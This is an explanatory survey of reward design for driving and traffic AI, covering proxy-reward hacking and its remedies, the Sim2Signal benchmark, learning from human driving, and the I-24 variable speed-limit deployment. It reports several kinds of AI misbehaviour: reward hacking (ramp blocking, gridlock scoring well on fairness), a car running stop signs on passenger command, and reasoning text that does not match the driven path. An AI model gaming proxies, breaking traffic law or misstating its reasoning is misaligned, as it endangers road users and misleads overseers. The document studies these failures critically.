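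Developers of chatbots use a related penalty, which compares only the choices two policies make in the same situation. Small differences in choices can add up, as when a car that brakes a little harder at every step ends up stationary. In the traffic experiment, this simpler penalty still did fairly well, at −1.29 to −1.33. The gap was much wider in a simulation of insulin treatment, where the simpler penalty gave no improvement over the base policy.

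Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and report the one that did best on the true goal. This limits what these figures show, because a designer who could measure the true goal that easily would not need a proxy.

### Training against the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but drop the assumption that one particular formula deserves trust. Their method considers every possible true goal that has correlation r with the proxy. For a given policy, it finds the goal in this set on which the policy would do worst, and then it changes the policy to do better on that goal. This is a max-min problem: maximise the minimum. The worst case turns out to have an exact formula. In units of standard deviations, it is

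r·p − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − p²)

where p is the policy's average proxy reward, counted from the reference policy's average (Liu and colleagues call the base policy the reference policy). Take the half-time ramp blocker again, with r at 0.6 and a proxy gain of 3. The first term is 1.8 and the second is about 3.1, so in the worst case the blocker does 1.3 standard deviations worse than ordinary driving. Training would reject it.

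The formula is close to the earlier one, and much of the practical difference comes from how carefully χ² is estimated. Both methods estimate it by training a second neural network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original version trained this network too little, so the policy could still reach situations that never occur in ordinary driving. When they trained the network more thoroughly and used the new objective, their detector found no such situations in the traffic experiment.

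Liu and colleagues use a different scale, on which the reference policy scores −1,004. Their policy scored −750 on the true goal, worse than the earlier method's −666. Its advantage is in the worst case, where it scored −268 standard deviations and the earlier method about −19,600. Those scores come from goals that no sensible traffic engineer would have. When Liu and colleagues allowed only goals built from speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, the worst cases were −0.06 for the new policy and −0.69 for the earlier one, a much smaller difference.

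That narrower version shows which part of the goal the policy is most vulnerable to. For the max-min policy, nearly all the weight in the worst-case goal fell on the distance between cars, so an engineer would know to look at following distances first.

The method also needs a value for r, and the traffic results depend heavily on it. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. The policy beat the reference policy on the true goal only at 0.3 and 0.4. At the other seven values it did worse, which is reward hacking by the definition above, even though the method is meant to prevent it. They did choose 0.3, one of the two good values, using only the worst-case score and not the true goal. They suggest estimating r from a sample of situations where the true reward is known. Somebody would have to supply that reward, which leads to the problem of learning goals from people.

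### Checking the formula by hand

Some mistakes in reward functions can be found without a training run. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) applies eight sanity checks to the reward functions in published research on self-driving, and several of these checks can be done with little more than pencil and paper.

One check is to compare the formula's ranking of a few simple trips with the ranking people would give. Suppose a formula takes off one point per second to discourage dawdling and 50 points for a crash, and a crash ends the trip. A car stuck behind a stopped van for two minutes loses 120 points, but only 50 if it drives into the van straight away. The formula ranks the crash higher, which no engineer wants, because of two reasonable-looking penalties and the decision to stop counting after a crash.

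A related check is to calculate how often a car could crash and still score better under the formula by driving than by staying parked. If a car earns one point per kilometre and loses 100 for a crash, the break-even rate is one crash every 100 kilometres. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the published formulas that gave enough detail. Even under the strictest one, driving would score better than staying parked for a car that crashes far more often than their estimate for drunk teenage drivers.

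Other checks look for attributes that people care about but the formula omits, attributes it counts twice, and loopholes that a policy could learn to exploit. They also cover hints added to speed up learning, which can change what the best policy is. Another concern is adjusting the formula until the behaviour looks right, which may fit it to one simulator. Knox and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the reward functions they could check. These were research formulas, and a company may add rules and onboard checks like those Waymo describes to its product. Still, the researchers had thought about driving for months, and the errors could be found by reading their papers. A ranked rulebook, like the one Censi and colleagues tested, avoids having to set how many kilometres of travel offset a crash.

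### A second simulator in place of the street

A policy with a sensible goal can still fail when it moves from the simulator to real streets. This sim-to-real gap is hard to study on real streets because sensors, drivers and weather all differ from the simulator at the same time, so nobody can tell which difference caused a failure. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) separate the causes by using a second simulator as the "real" world. They train traffic-light policies in CityFlow, move them to SUMO, and change one thing at a time.

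They divide the gap into four parts:

- The observation gap is a difference in what the detectors report. Readings are noisy, detectors fail, or they cover only the last few metres before the stop line.
- The action gap is a difference in what happens after the policy picks a signal. The change comes late, or the rules of the signal controller forbid it.
- The transition gap is a difference in how traffic moves, for instance in snow.
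- The reward gap is a difference between the goal in training and the goal that the city has.

These make 33 settings in total. The team tested them on ten road networks with between 1 and 16 signals, modelled on Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. They used two learned controllers, DQN and PressLight. DQN estimates the long-run reward of each signal and picks the one with the highest estimate. PressLight learns from the difference between the queues before and after the junction. With 18 remedies, this came to 3,760 runs, each covering an hour of traffic.

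Before adding any gap, the team adjusted the two simulators until the same policy produced average travel times that differed by at most 19 seconds. Larger differences therefore come mainly from the changes the team made afterwards. The team did only one training run for each combination, so small differences between remedies may be due to chance.

### Signals that change too late

Delay did the most damage. Many real signals show a countdown before they change, so when a policy selects green for the northern approach, the light may not change for 20 seconds. The learned controllers make a decision every 10 seconds, so with a delay of 20 to 60 seconds, two to six decisions are always pending.

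The table gives average travel times in seconds for the DQN controller in SUMO. The first column has no delay, and the others have a delay of 20 seconds. Max-pressure control is a fixed rule, with no learning, that gives green to the direction with the largest difference between the queue before the junction and the queue after it.

| Network | No delay | No remedy | Trained with the delay | Predicts the delayed state | Max-pressure rule |
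|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 1 signal | 151 | 516 | 509 | 167 | 567 |
| Bullhead City, 1 signal | 127 | 2,171 | 238 | 139 | 280 |
| Cologne, 1 signal | 55 | 188 | 174 | 58 | 193 |
| Hangzhou, 1 signal | 114 | 356 | 334 | 327 | 505 |
| Tempe, 16 signals | 82 | 554 | 390 | 96 | 582 |

With delayed signal changes, only 112 vehicles got through the Bullhead City junction in the hour, compared with 1,374 when the signals changed immediately. The likely reason is that the policy reacts to a queue that will have changed by the time its decision takes effect. It selects green for the northern approach, detects a queue still there ten seconds later, and selects green again. When the green comes, the northern approach may already be emptying while the queue grows on another road. The max-pressure rule also performs worse with the delay, so the problem is not limited to machine learning. Any controller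 that reacts quickly to current traffic will struggle if its decisions take effect late.

The results of the remedies support this explanation. At most of these junctions, training with the delay helped little if the policy still acted on current detector readings. Predicting the traffic at the time the decision would take effect removed most of the loss, and this still worked when the true delay was longer than the remedy assumed. On the 16-signal Tempe network, a remedy designed for a 20-second delay cut the extra travel time under a 60-second delay from 450 seconds to 64. At the Hangzhou junction it achieved almost nothing, and *Sim2Signal* does not explain why.

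Forbidden signal changes did much less harm. On the Arizona networks, for which the team had real signal plans, some settings prohibited about 43% of the changes a policy might choose. When the policy chose a prohibited change, the signal stayed as it was. All the remedies helped, and they helped more when a filter replaced illegal choices with the policy's best legal one. The filter follows the same idea as a safety guard, and it may work so well here because the rules are written down, so it has nothing to estimate.

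### When the remedy is worse

No remedy for faulty detectors or changed traffic worked everywhere, and some losses without a remedy were very large. At the single Bullhead City junction, the DQN controller averaged 2,333 seconds per vehicle when detectors covered only the last 100 metres before the stop line. Real equipment covers even less, since cameras reach about 60 metres and loops in the road 35 at most. A timer that changed the signal every 30 seconds and used no detectors averaged 183 seconds. Reconstructing the true vehicle counts from the faulty ones reduced the DQN controller's average to 127 seconds.

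Simulated snow had a similar effect in Tempe. The team cut the cars' acceleration from 2.6 to 0.5 metres per second squared and weakened their brakes. Average travel time at the single junction rose from 151 to 1,179 seconds with the learned controller, compared with 221 seconds with the timer. The best remedy, which estimates how the cars now move and retrains the policy on that estimate, reduced the learned controller's average to about 214 seconds, hardly better than the timer's.

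Domain randomisation, a popular remedy, trains a policy in many randomly altered versions of the simulator, in the hope that the real street will be like another version. On Bullhead City's three-signal network, with noise, failed detectors and limited range combined, it cut PressLight's travel time from 2,251 seconds to 164. On Ingolstadt's seven-signal network, where the only fault was that one detector in twenty failed, it raised travel time from 82 seconds to 419. The other five remedies also raised it, to between 131 and 458 seconds. All six treated policies were therefore slower than the timer, which took 107 seconds, although the untreated policy had been faster.

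The untreated policy coped well with a few dead detectors, so part of the explanation may be that there was little to repair. The remedies had been trained for much heavier faults and performed worse in light ones as a result. The team found the same pattern on the least congested network, a single junction in Ingolstadt, where remedies often did more harm than good. The largest losses and the largest recoveries both tended to occur on crowded networks. Across fault types, however, the size of the loss was a poor guide to how well remedies would work. Delay caused the biggest losses and was among the easiest to fix, while detector failure caused the smallest losses of any detector fault, and remedies tended to make it worse.

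Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that the better remedies tend to estimate what has changed, such as the true count behind a noisy reading, instead of training the policy to ignore the change. They acknowledge exceptions, such as changed traffic, where randomising the cars' behaviour worked about as well as estimating it.

The comparison also favors the remedies, because for each one the team reports the five versions of the policy that performed best after the move. A city would have to choose one version before knowing how well it would perform.

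### A goal the simulator could not measure

Agencies care about more than delay, but CityFlow cannot calculate emissions or near-crashes. To imitate this mismatch, the team trained controllers on their usual rewards, then evaluated them in SUMO against a goal not used in their training. One version of the goal stressed efficiency. Each of the others gave a weight of 2 to carbon dioxide, fairness between approaches or near-crashes, and a smaller weight to queues. The fairness version also gave a smaller weight to waiting time. For comparison, the team trained an "oracle" policy directly on the new goal in SUMO. The original policies generally scored worse than the oracle, as expected.

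Three remedies estimated the new goal from a single total score for each hour of traffic. Two of them typically did worse than doing nothing. Only the third, which estimates the hidden weights and retrains, improved results overall. It can't do worse than the original policy, because it keeps that policy as a candidate and uses it whenever it finds nothing better. With PressLight, it kept the original policy for every goal on all five networks with several signals, so its scores there were identical to the original policy's.

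The first version of the fairness goal measured the difference between the number of vehicles served on each approach, together with the queues. A policy that produced gridlock scored better than a fair one, because the counts were equal when no vehicles moved. The team noticed this and added a penalty for waiting time. They deserve credit for reporting the loophole, which is another form of the on-ramp blockade and appeared even though the benchmark's designers were thinking about wrong goals.

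The safety goal seems to have kept a similar loophole, because cars that hardly move seldom come close to hitting each other. It penalises near-crashes, which it defines as moments when a car would hit the car ahead within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. It also penalises queues slightly, but not waiting time. When the team trained the DQN oracle on this goal at the single Cologne junction, the number of vehicles getting through in the hour fell from 1,994 to 1,001, and average travel time rose from 55 to 371 seconds. Throughput also fell by about half at the single Hangzhou junction and on Ingolstadt's seven-signal network. It barely changed in Tempe and Bullhead City, so the goal does not always hold up traffic, but a city that adopted it would run that risk.

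The emissions goal produced a milder case. On the Ingolstadt network, the remedy that infers the weights cut carbon dioxide from 222 to 175 kilograms in the hour, but it also cut the number of vehicles served from 2,950 to 2,181. Emissions per vehicle served therefore rose by about 6%.

In all these cases the oracle or the remedy worked towards what the experiment called the real objective, which was only the last formula in the chain. Nothing in the simulator could identify the standstill in Cologne as a failure, so a researcher had to find it by reading the other columns of the results.

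### What the simulated street leaves out

*Sim2Signal* understandably leaves pedestrians to future work, but controlling its simulated signals is easier than controlling a city's because they never have to let anyone cross on foot. The safety goal also can't include near-misses between turning cars and people on a crossing. Among vehicles, it counts near-crashes only between a car and the one ahead, not between vehicles on crossing paths.

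Actual crashes are missing because SUMO turns would-be crashes into emergency stops. A simulator contains only the mistakes its developers thought of, and SUMO's developers left out fatal ones, which was reasonable for their purpose. Near-crashes can stand in for crashes only if the two rise and fall together, and a policy that trains on near-crashes may break that link, just as the car on the ramp broke the link between speed and commuting.

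The benchmark also keeps the amount of traffic the same in both simulators and has no lane closures. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) separately simulated crowds from special events, roads that lost capacity after an incident, and failed sensors. Real disturbances tend to occur together. A collision in the snow closes a lane, sends drivers down other streets and may disable a detector. Results for each problem alone don't show how a controller would handle this combination. *Sim2Signal* combines detector faults with each other, but not with snow or delay.

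The benchmark also omits actuated signals, which many cities use. It compares learned controllers only with a timer and the max-pressure rule. Actuated signals hold a green a little longer while detectors still register approaching cars and cut it short when the road is empty, and they are harder to beat than a timer. In good conditions the DQN controller reduced average travel time at the Bullhead City junction to 127 seconds, compared with 183 under the timer, but a buyer cannot tell from this how much of the gain would remain over the actuated signals already installed there.

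The remedies also carry a risk that doesn't arise in a simulator. The team allowed each one up to 100 runs in the "real" environment. On an actual junction that would be 100 hours of traffic, some of it under policies that were still learning, with people in the cars. The Nashville speed-limit controllers avoided this risk by learning only in a simulator.

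## Benchmark tests of cars that learn from people

A car can also learn what people want from people, without a hand-written reward function. It can copy recorded driving, infer a reward from it, learn from people's choices between manoeuvres, or follow instructions in words. Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of driving situations with a scoring rule. The scoring rule is usually a hand-written formula too.

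### Copying recorded driving

In imitation learning, the policy receives what the sensors recorded at one moment and predicts the car's path over the next few seconds. Training minimises

average of |predicted path − path the person drove|

over all the recorded moments, where the bars stand for the total gap between matching points on the two paths. Nobody has to define good driving, but the objective covers only situations that the human driver got into. Suppose a small steering error leaves the car 10 centimetres from the middle of its lane. People mostly stay near the middle, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back there, and the next prediction will probably be slightly worse. If the deviation grows by a fifth every second, it reaches 62 centimetres after ten seconds and 3.8 metres, more than a lane's width, after twenty. Training doesn't reveal the problem, because every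 prediction starts from where the human was.

Errors don't always build up like this. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a small policy that copied about 3.3 hours of driving and then drove for hours in a simulator without a collision. It sometimes returned to the road after leaving it, although the recordings contained no examples of this. However, the road was otherwise empty, and the policy copied the simulator's own autopilot.

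A policy can also learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action, a problem researchers call causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that receives the car's speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the recording has ten moments per second, the right action is to stay put at 299 of the 300 moments. A policy that repeats its last action gets all 299 right without using the traffic light, but on the road it would never set off. More recordings of the same kind would not change the proportion it gets right.

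One remedy is to hide the cue. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), a system called ChauffeurNet did this by randomly withholding the car's past motion during training. Another remedy is to let the policy drive and ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reaches. This also addresses the accumulating errors, but expert time is expensive.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

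Many benchmarks replay logged drives. The system plans a path from a recorded moment, and a computer scores the plan without carrying it out. In a reactive test, a simulator carries out the plan, other traffic responds, and the system continues from its new position.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from open-loop and closed-loop tests. How closely a system matched the human driver's path was a poor guide to its score in reactive traffic. Of seven systems, UniAD came closest to the human path but had the second-lowest score in reactive traffic, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt's error was about a quarter larger, yet it had the highest score, 65.9. An earlier experiment cited in the paper helps to explain this. A simple network that received only the car's speed and acceleration, and no information about the road,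 matched the best systems on one replayed benchmark.

NAVSIM, a newer replayed benchmark, scores each four-second plan with a formula instead:

score = N × D × (5T + 5P + 2C)/12

N falls if the car causes a collision, D falls if it leaves the drivable area, and either can reduce the whole score to zero. T stands for time to collision, P for progress and C for comfort. Bench2Drive, a reactive benchmark, has 220 short routes. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that finishes the route but commits both infractions scores 42 out of 100. The table shows the eight systems for which Wang and colleagues found complete results on both benchmarks.

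| System | NAVSIM score (replayed) | Progress part of NAVSIM | Bench2Drive score (reactive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The NAVSIM and Bench2Drive rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but SafeDrive drops from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises as slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because the Bench2Drive scores in the table come from a version of the test that reports slow driving separately, and two of the systems that overtook SafeDrive made less progress than it on NAVSIM.

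Testing a car against replayed traffic can make it look worse or better than it is. If the car edges into a gap, the recorded driver behind it carries on, while a real one would probably brake. A replayed test also never shows whether the system can recover from its own mistakes. In a reactive test, simulated drivers respond to the car, but *DriveE2E* (2025) warns that they may react unrealistically, so the test can reward a car for exploiting behavior that real drivers wouldn't show. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) sensibly recommends using at least one test of each kind.

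### Inferring a reward from driving

Copying reproduces what drivers did but not why they did it. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to look for a reward function that would explain the driving. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes how the self-driving truck company Aurora does this. In the usual version, the probability that a person chooses a path depends on its reward R:

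P(path) = e^R(path) / (sum of e^R over all candidate paths)

Training adjusts the reward R to make the paths that people drove as probable as possible. Suppose a van blocks the lane, and R is 2 for passing it with plenty of room, 1 for squeezing past and 0 for waiting. The formula then predicts that 67% of drivers pass with plenty of room, 24% squeeze past and 9% wait. If most drivers in the recordings waited, training would raise the reward for waiting.

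According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the characteristic failure is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Adding 10 to all three rewards in the example changes none of the probabilities, so that ambiguity is harmless. Ambiguity about a driver's motive is more serious. A driver who waits behind the van may dislike crossing a solid line, fear oncoming traffic, or be about to park. All three motives fit the recording, but they lead to different behaviour on an empty road with a dashed line.

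Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act*, tested a reward of this kind in a system called CoPhy, although they don't use the term inverse reinforcement learning. A scorer learns to rate the human's path above the five candidates farthest from it, and its training objective has the same form as the formula above. Using the scorer as a reward in reinforcement learning raised CoPhy's NAVSIM score from 88.9 to 90.2. A hand-written reward raised it to 90.7, and the two together raised it to 91.4. The hand-written reward had an advantage because it covers the same five things as the NAVSIM formula. The paper reports no error bars, so the half-point difference between the two rewards may be due to chance.

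Some learned rewards come from people only indirectly. *IRL-VLA* (2025) describes a reward model that learns to predict the scores of human-designed metrics similar to NAVSIM's. The learned reward will probably omit anything those metrics omit.

### Learning from choices between manoeuvres

Often several manoeuvres are possible, and people can say which they prefer more easily than they can explain why. In preference learning, a person compares two driving clips, A and B, and picks one. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) sets out the standard model:

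P(person prefers A) = 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Here R is the total reward over a clip. If the two totals are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A's total is higher by 2, it predicts that 88% of people choose A. Training adjusts R to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning then uses R as the reward.

For *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), three people made 2,000 such choices in about ten hours. A car trained on the resulting reward completed on average 73% of the route in a simulated emergency-braking test and 63% in a left-turn test. The method's characteristic failure is that the reward can reflect only what the raters could see, and each clip lasted two seconds. In that time, a car waiting to merge looks the same as one that will keep blocking the ramp. Simulations have produced this kind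 of reward hacking.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Waymo, provides a much larger collection of human ratings. It has 4,021 twenty-second clips of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as a flock of birds on the road. Trained raters score three possible paths for a clip. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if faults combine. A system's plan gets the same score as a rated path if it stays close enough to that path, and the score falls quickly beyond that distance. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second or more, the limits after five seconds are 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise. At that speed and time, a plan 2.16 metres to the side of a path rated 10 scores 6.3.

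Closeness to the recorded drive did not guarantee a good rating here either. Poutine, which used the rating-based score as its reward in reinforcement learning, scored 7.99. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for closeness to the recorded path, scored 7.56. HMVLM, which used no reinforcement learning, scored 7.74. The three systems also had different training data, so the reward may not explain all of the difference in scores.

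No plan can score below 4, so a dangerous plan that follows a path rated 1 gets the same score as a sensible plan that the raters never considered. The hand-written formula for deductions also takes off as many points for needless braking and inefficiency together as for breaking the law, unless the rater takes off more.

Human raters are slow, so some developers use a model instead. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a method in which a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, generates the preferences that the car learns from. Someone still has to check whether people agree with those preferences.

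### Instructions in words

Telling the car what to do is the most direct method. CoPhy accepts commands such as "pull over". During training, a vision-language model describes each scene, including traffic signs and the driver's apparent intention. CoPhy learns to derive the same information from its sensors, so it no longer needs the vision-language model on the road. When a passenger gives a command, the encoded command replaces this information. The software then chooses

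the path with the highest physical score, among paths whose fit with the command is at least 0.7

CoPhy learned the physical score from expert driving. The score uses a four-second forecast of the scene. The scorer from the earlier experiment measures the fit.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which a car facing a stop sign is prompted to accelerate through the junction and does so. They describe this as "deliberate rule-breaking" and count it as evidence of "a crucial capability". In another example, the car runs a red light after a passenger claims to be in a hurry because of an urgent situation and tells it to. They do not report how often the car obeys.

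The car follows the passenger's intention, or at least what the passenger wants at that moment. A driver on the crossing road relies on the stop sign but can't command the car, and neither can a pedestrian or the legislature that required the stop. Wu and colleagues reply that CoPhy still enforces physical safety, so it carries out commands without collisions. But a forecast can only include what the sensors have detected, and stop signs are especially useful where a parked van might hide a cyclist.

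The design makes this behaviour likely, because the command replaces the information about traffic signs. Without a command, CoPhy got a perfect score for traffic lights on the second version of NAVSIM. Wu and colleagues found that driving scores peaked when the required fit was 0.6, but chose 0.7 to make the car follow commands more strictly. On a conference checklist, they answered that the question about safeguards against misuse did not apply because the model posed no high risk. A rulebook that ranks traffic law above the passenger's wishes would be a better design. The passenger could still ask the car to pull over, change lanes or slow down, and the car would choose a lawful way to do so.

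Instructions can also be too vague. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) drew ten principles, including courage, moderation and benevolence, from 131 Confucian classics. At a narrow gap in traffic, courage and moderation could easily call for different actions. The system therefore also has 135 worked driving cases, which a language model drafted and one of the researchers, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, revised. For each decision, the language model that drives receives the three most similar cases.

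Bi and colleagues tested the system on a simulated motorway at three levels of traffic, with 200 runs at each level. The system made 30 decisions without a crash in 93%, 86% and 72% of runs, compared with 85%, 63.5% and 47% for the best alternative, but it was somewhat less efficient. It also retrieves similar cases in a new way, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures alone how much the Confucian principles contributed.

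### Does the written reasoning match the driving?

Vision-language-action models take in camera images, write down what the car should do and why, and then produce a path. A supervisor could learn a lot from the text if the path depended on it. But *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some models produce both from the same visual information, without making the path depend on the text.

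In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects the path it plans. They rewrote the reasoning and had the model compute the path again. They subtracted the effect of rewording that kept the meaning, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. With Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more when the reasoning was missing or meaningless (about 16% on average) than when its meaning changed (about 3%).

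They also checked whether a car that announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 cases, but Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 and the related Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. Part of this mismatch may come from the method, which is based on the side where the path ends, so a bend in the road can be mistaken for a manoeuvre.

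*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example of how this happens. Alpamayo 1.5 generated a plan to nudge left to avoid a bin, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road curved right, the car's path ended 6.58 metres to the right of where it had been heading. Bends may not explain the whole difference, though, because AutoVLA's driving matched its words in 66 of 74 cases on the same collection of drives that Manalu and colleagues used for Alpamayo.

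Yu, Feng and Elbaum collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 and had people judge them with the road layout in view. They found 50 of the texts unreliable, mostly because they described something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that didn't match the text. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The researchers chose scenes to cover many kinds of driving, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

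A mismatch could therefore serve as a warning. Yu, Feng and Elbaum gave language models the text, the path and the position of the lane, and the best model caught 21 of the 26 mismatches with four false alarms. It was less precise at detecting unsafe paths, flagging seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. People had already removed the unreliable texts by hand, which nobody could do in a moving car.

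Training that improves a model's driving does not necessarily improve its explanations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. After training, the path was often closer to the human's, but the reasoning was no better or had got worse. The researchers then trained a model with an extra reward for reasoning whose steps were consistent with the scene, each other and the path. It scored 18% higher on faithful reasoning than a model trained on path error alone, and its driving remained competitive. The researchers acknowledge that a model could pass all these checks and still compute its path in a way that its stated reasoning does not describe.

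### Learned goals and fixed rules

The case for learning goals from people is that nobody can write down everything they want from a driver. Xu and colleagues point out that standard formulas penalise a car for leaving the road, even when driving partly off it is a reasonable way to avoid an emergency. The time to a collision with a flock of birds is also hard to compute. Bagnell adds that other road users need a truck to be predictable, and that inflexible rules make it drive like a robot.

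Cars that learn from people can pick up their bad habits. If five drivers pass a 30 mph sign at 29, 33, 34, 35 and 38 mph, a car trained to copy them has the smallest error at 34 mph, so it learns to speed. Benchmarks can hide such habits. The newer version of the NAVSIM score does not penalise a plan for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it too, which is fair when a van blocks the lane but also excuses carelessness. Learned goals are also hard to inspect. Anyone can read a speed limit in a rulebook, but a learned reward is a large set of numbers, and engineers mostly have to test it on many scenes to find out what it favours. A separate score for legality, like the one in *DriveReward* (2026), at least makes that part of the reward visible. Adding DriveReward's learned scores to rule-based rewards made driving safer but slightly less efficient.

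Developers therefore combine the two, as Waymo does with its onboard checking layer. Aurora's software proposes many paths, ranks them with a learned reward and starts to follow the best one, and it repeats this many times a second. It proposes only paths that a truck could physically drive. The ranking also includes fixed rules, which Bagnell calls invariants. One forbids the truck to avoid a collision by causing another. These rules matter most in rare situations, such as wrong-way traffic on a motorway, where even expert drivers have little experience for the software to copy. Nvidia trained Alpamayo-R1 with a reward for agreement between text and path, but Yu, Feng and Elbaum note that this reward works only during training and does not check for agreement on the road.

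Bagnell explains Aurora's design but reports no test results, and concedes that a fixed rule depends on the rest of the software. The rule "Don't depart the roadway", for example, works only if the truck can tell where the roadway is. It would also forbid swerving partly off the road in an emergency, which Xu and colleagues consider reasonable, so an engineer who writes the rule has to decide in advance whether to allow an exception.

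## Field deployments in traffic management

Engineers have put fixed rules around a learned policy that sets variable speed limits on Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee. The policy has controlled the limits on 67 overhead sign gantries along 17 miles since 8 March 2024, and it affects about 160,000 commuters a day. Zhang and colleagues, of Vanderbilt University, described it as still running in their 2025 evaluation. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* page, the policy's wider traffic system is in operation, and the state is working to extend it to the roads alongside.

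A deployment shows how a learned policy performs with real sensors and drivers, but nobody can repeat the same traffic conditions with different software. Castro and Barbour (2025) explain in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* that the state also didn't want to switch the signs off for comparison, because drivers might have lost a benefit.

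### Five numbers in, one speed limit out

The gantries stand about half a mile apart. Each has its own controller, and all the controllers use the same policy. Every 30 seconds, a controller receives the average speed and the occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover the sensor) from a radar sensor near its own gantry, and the same readings for the next gantry upstream. It also receives the speed limit that the next controller downstream has just chosen. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The controllers decide in turn, starting with the one furthest downstream, so a low limit at a traffic jam affects the limits chosen upstream.

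The reward has three parts:

reward = w₁ × adaptability + w₂ × safety + w₃ × mobility

The adaptability term penalises a high speed limit in congested traffic. The safety term favours limits that step down smoothly before the end of a queue, and the mobility term favours high limits when traffic allows them. *MARVEL* (2023), an earlier simulation paper, contains the formulas and the weights w. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, all three terms score the posted limits against traffic conditions. None counts crashes, so a well-ordered sequence of limits is a proxy for safe driving.

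The team trained eight controllers on a simulated seven-mile stretch with a busy on-ramp. A queue formed in the first hour, when 1,850 vehicles per lane arrived, and cleared in the second, when half as many arrived. The team assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although each driver who obeys slows the cars behind. The team then tested the policy with 34 controllers on a simulated copy of the whole westbound road.

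The controllers' observations in real traffic still differed from those in simulation. In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues compared observations from ten simulated runs with observations from ten real rush hours. The real days varied, but they differed more from the simulation than from one another. *Sim2Signal* imitated this sim-to-real gap with a second simulator.

### One decision, step by step

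A US standard for road signs allows the speed limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next when traffic is slowing. Before the policy picks a limit, a filter called an action mask removes any choice that would break this rule. Three safety guards then correct the policy's choice before it goes to the sign.

Suppose the next controller downstream has chosen 40 mph, and traffic at this gantry is moving at 52.

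1. The mask removes 60 and 70, because either would leave drivers with a drop of more than 10 mph. The policy can pick 30, 40 or 50, and it picks 30.
2. The speed-matching guard keeps limits close to the actual speed of traffic. When the policy picks 30, the guard rounds the measured speed up to the next multiple of ten, here 60. It compares this with the downstream limit plus 10, here 50, and takes the lower number. The limit is now 50.
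3. The maximum-limit guard caps the result at the highest limit allowed at that gantry. The maximum here is 70, so nothing changes. Where the maximum is 55, a choice of 70 would become 55. Operators can also set a lower maximum, for instance during roadworks.
4. The last guard removes isolated jumps. If the gantry upstream shows 40, drivers would pass 40, 50 and 40 in a row. The guard replaces the middle number with the higher of its two neighbours, so the sign shows 40.

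The earlier version of the last guard used the lower neighbour. In a row of 30, 60 and 50, it would have changed the 60 to 30, while the current version changes it to 50. The current rule is less cautious but lets drivers speed up sooner. Traffic measurements cannot show how much caution people want.

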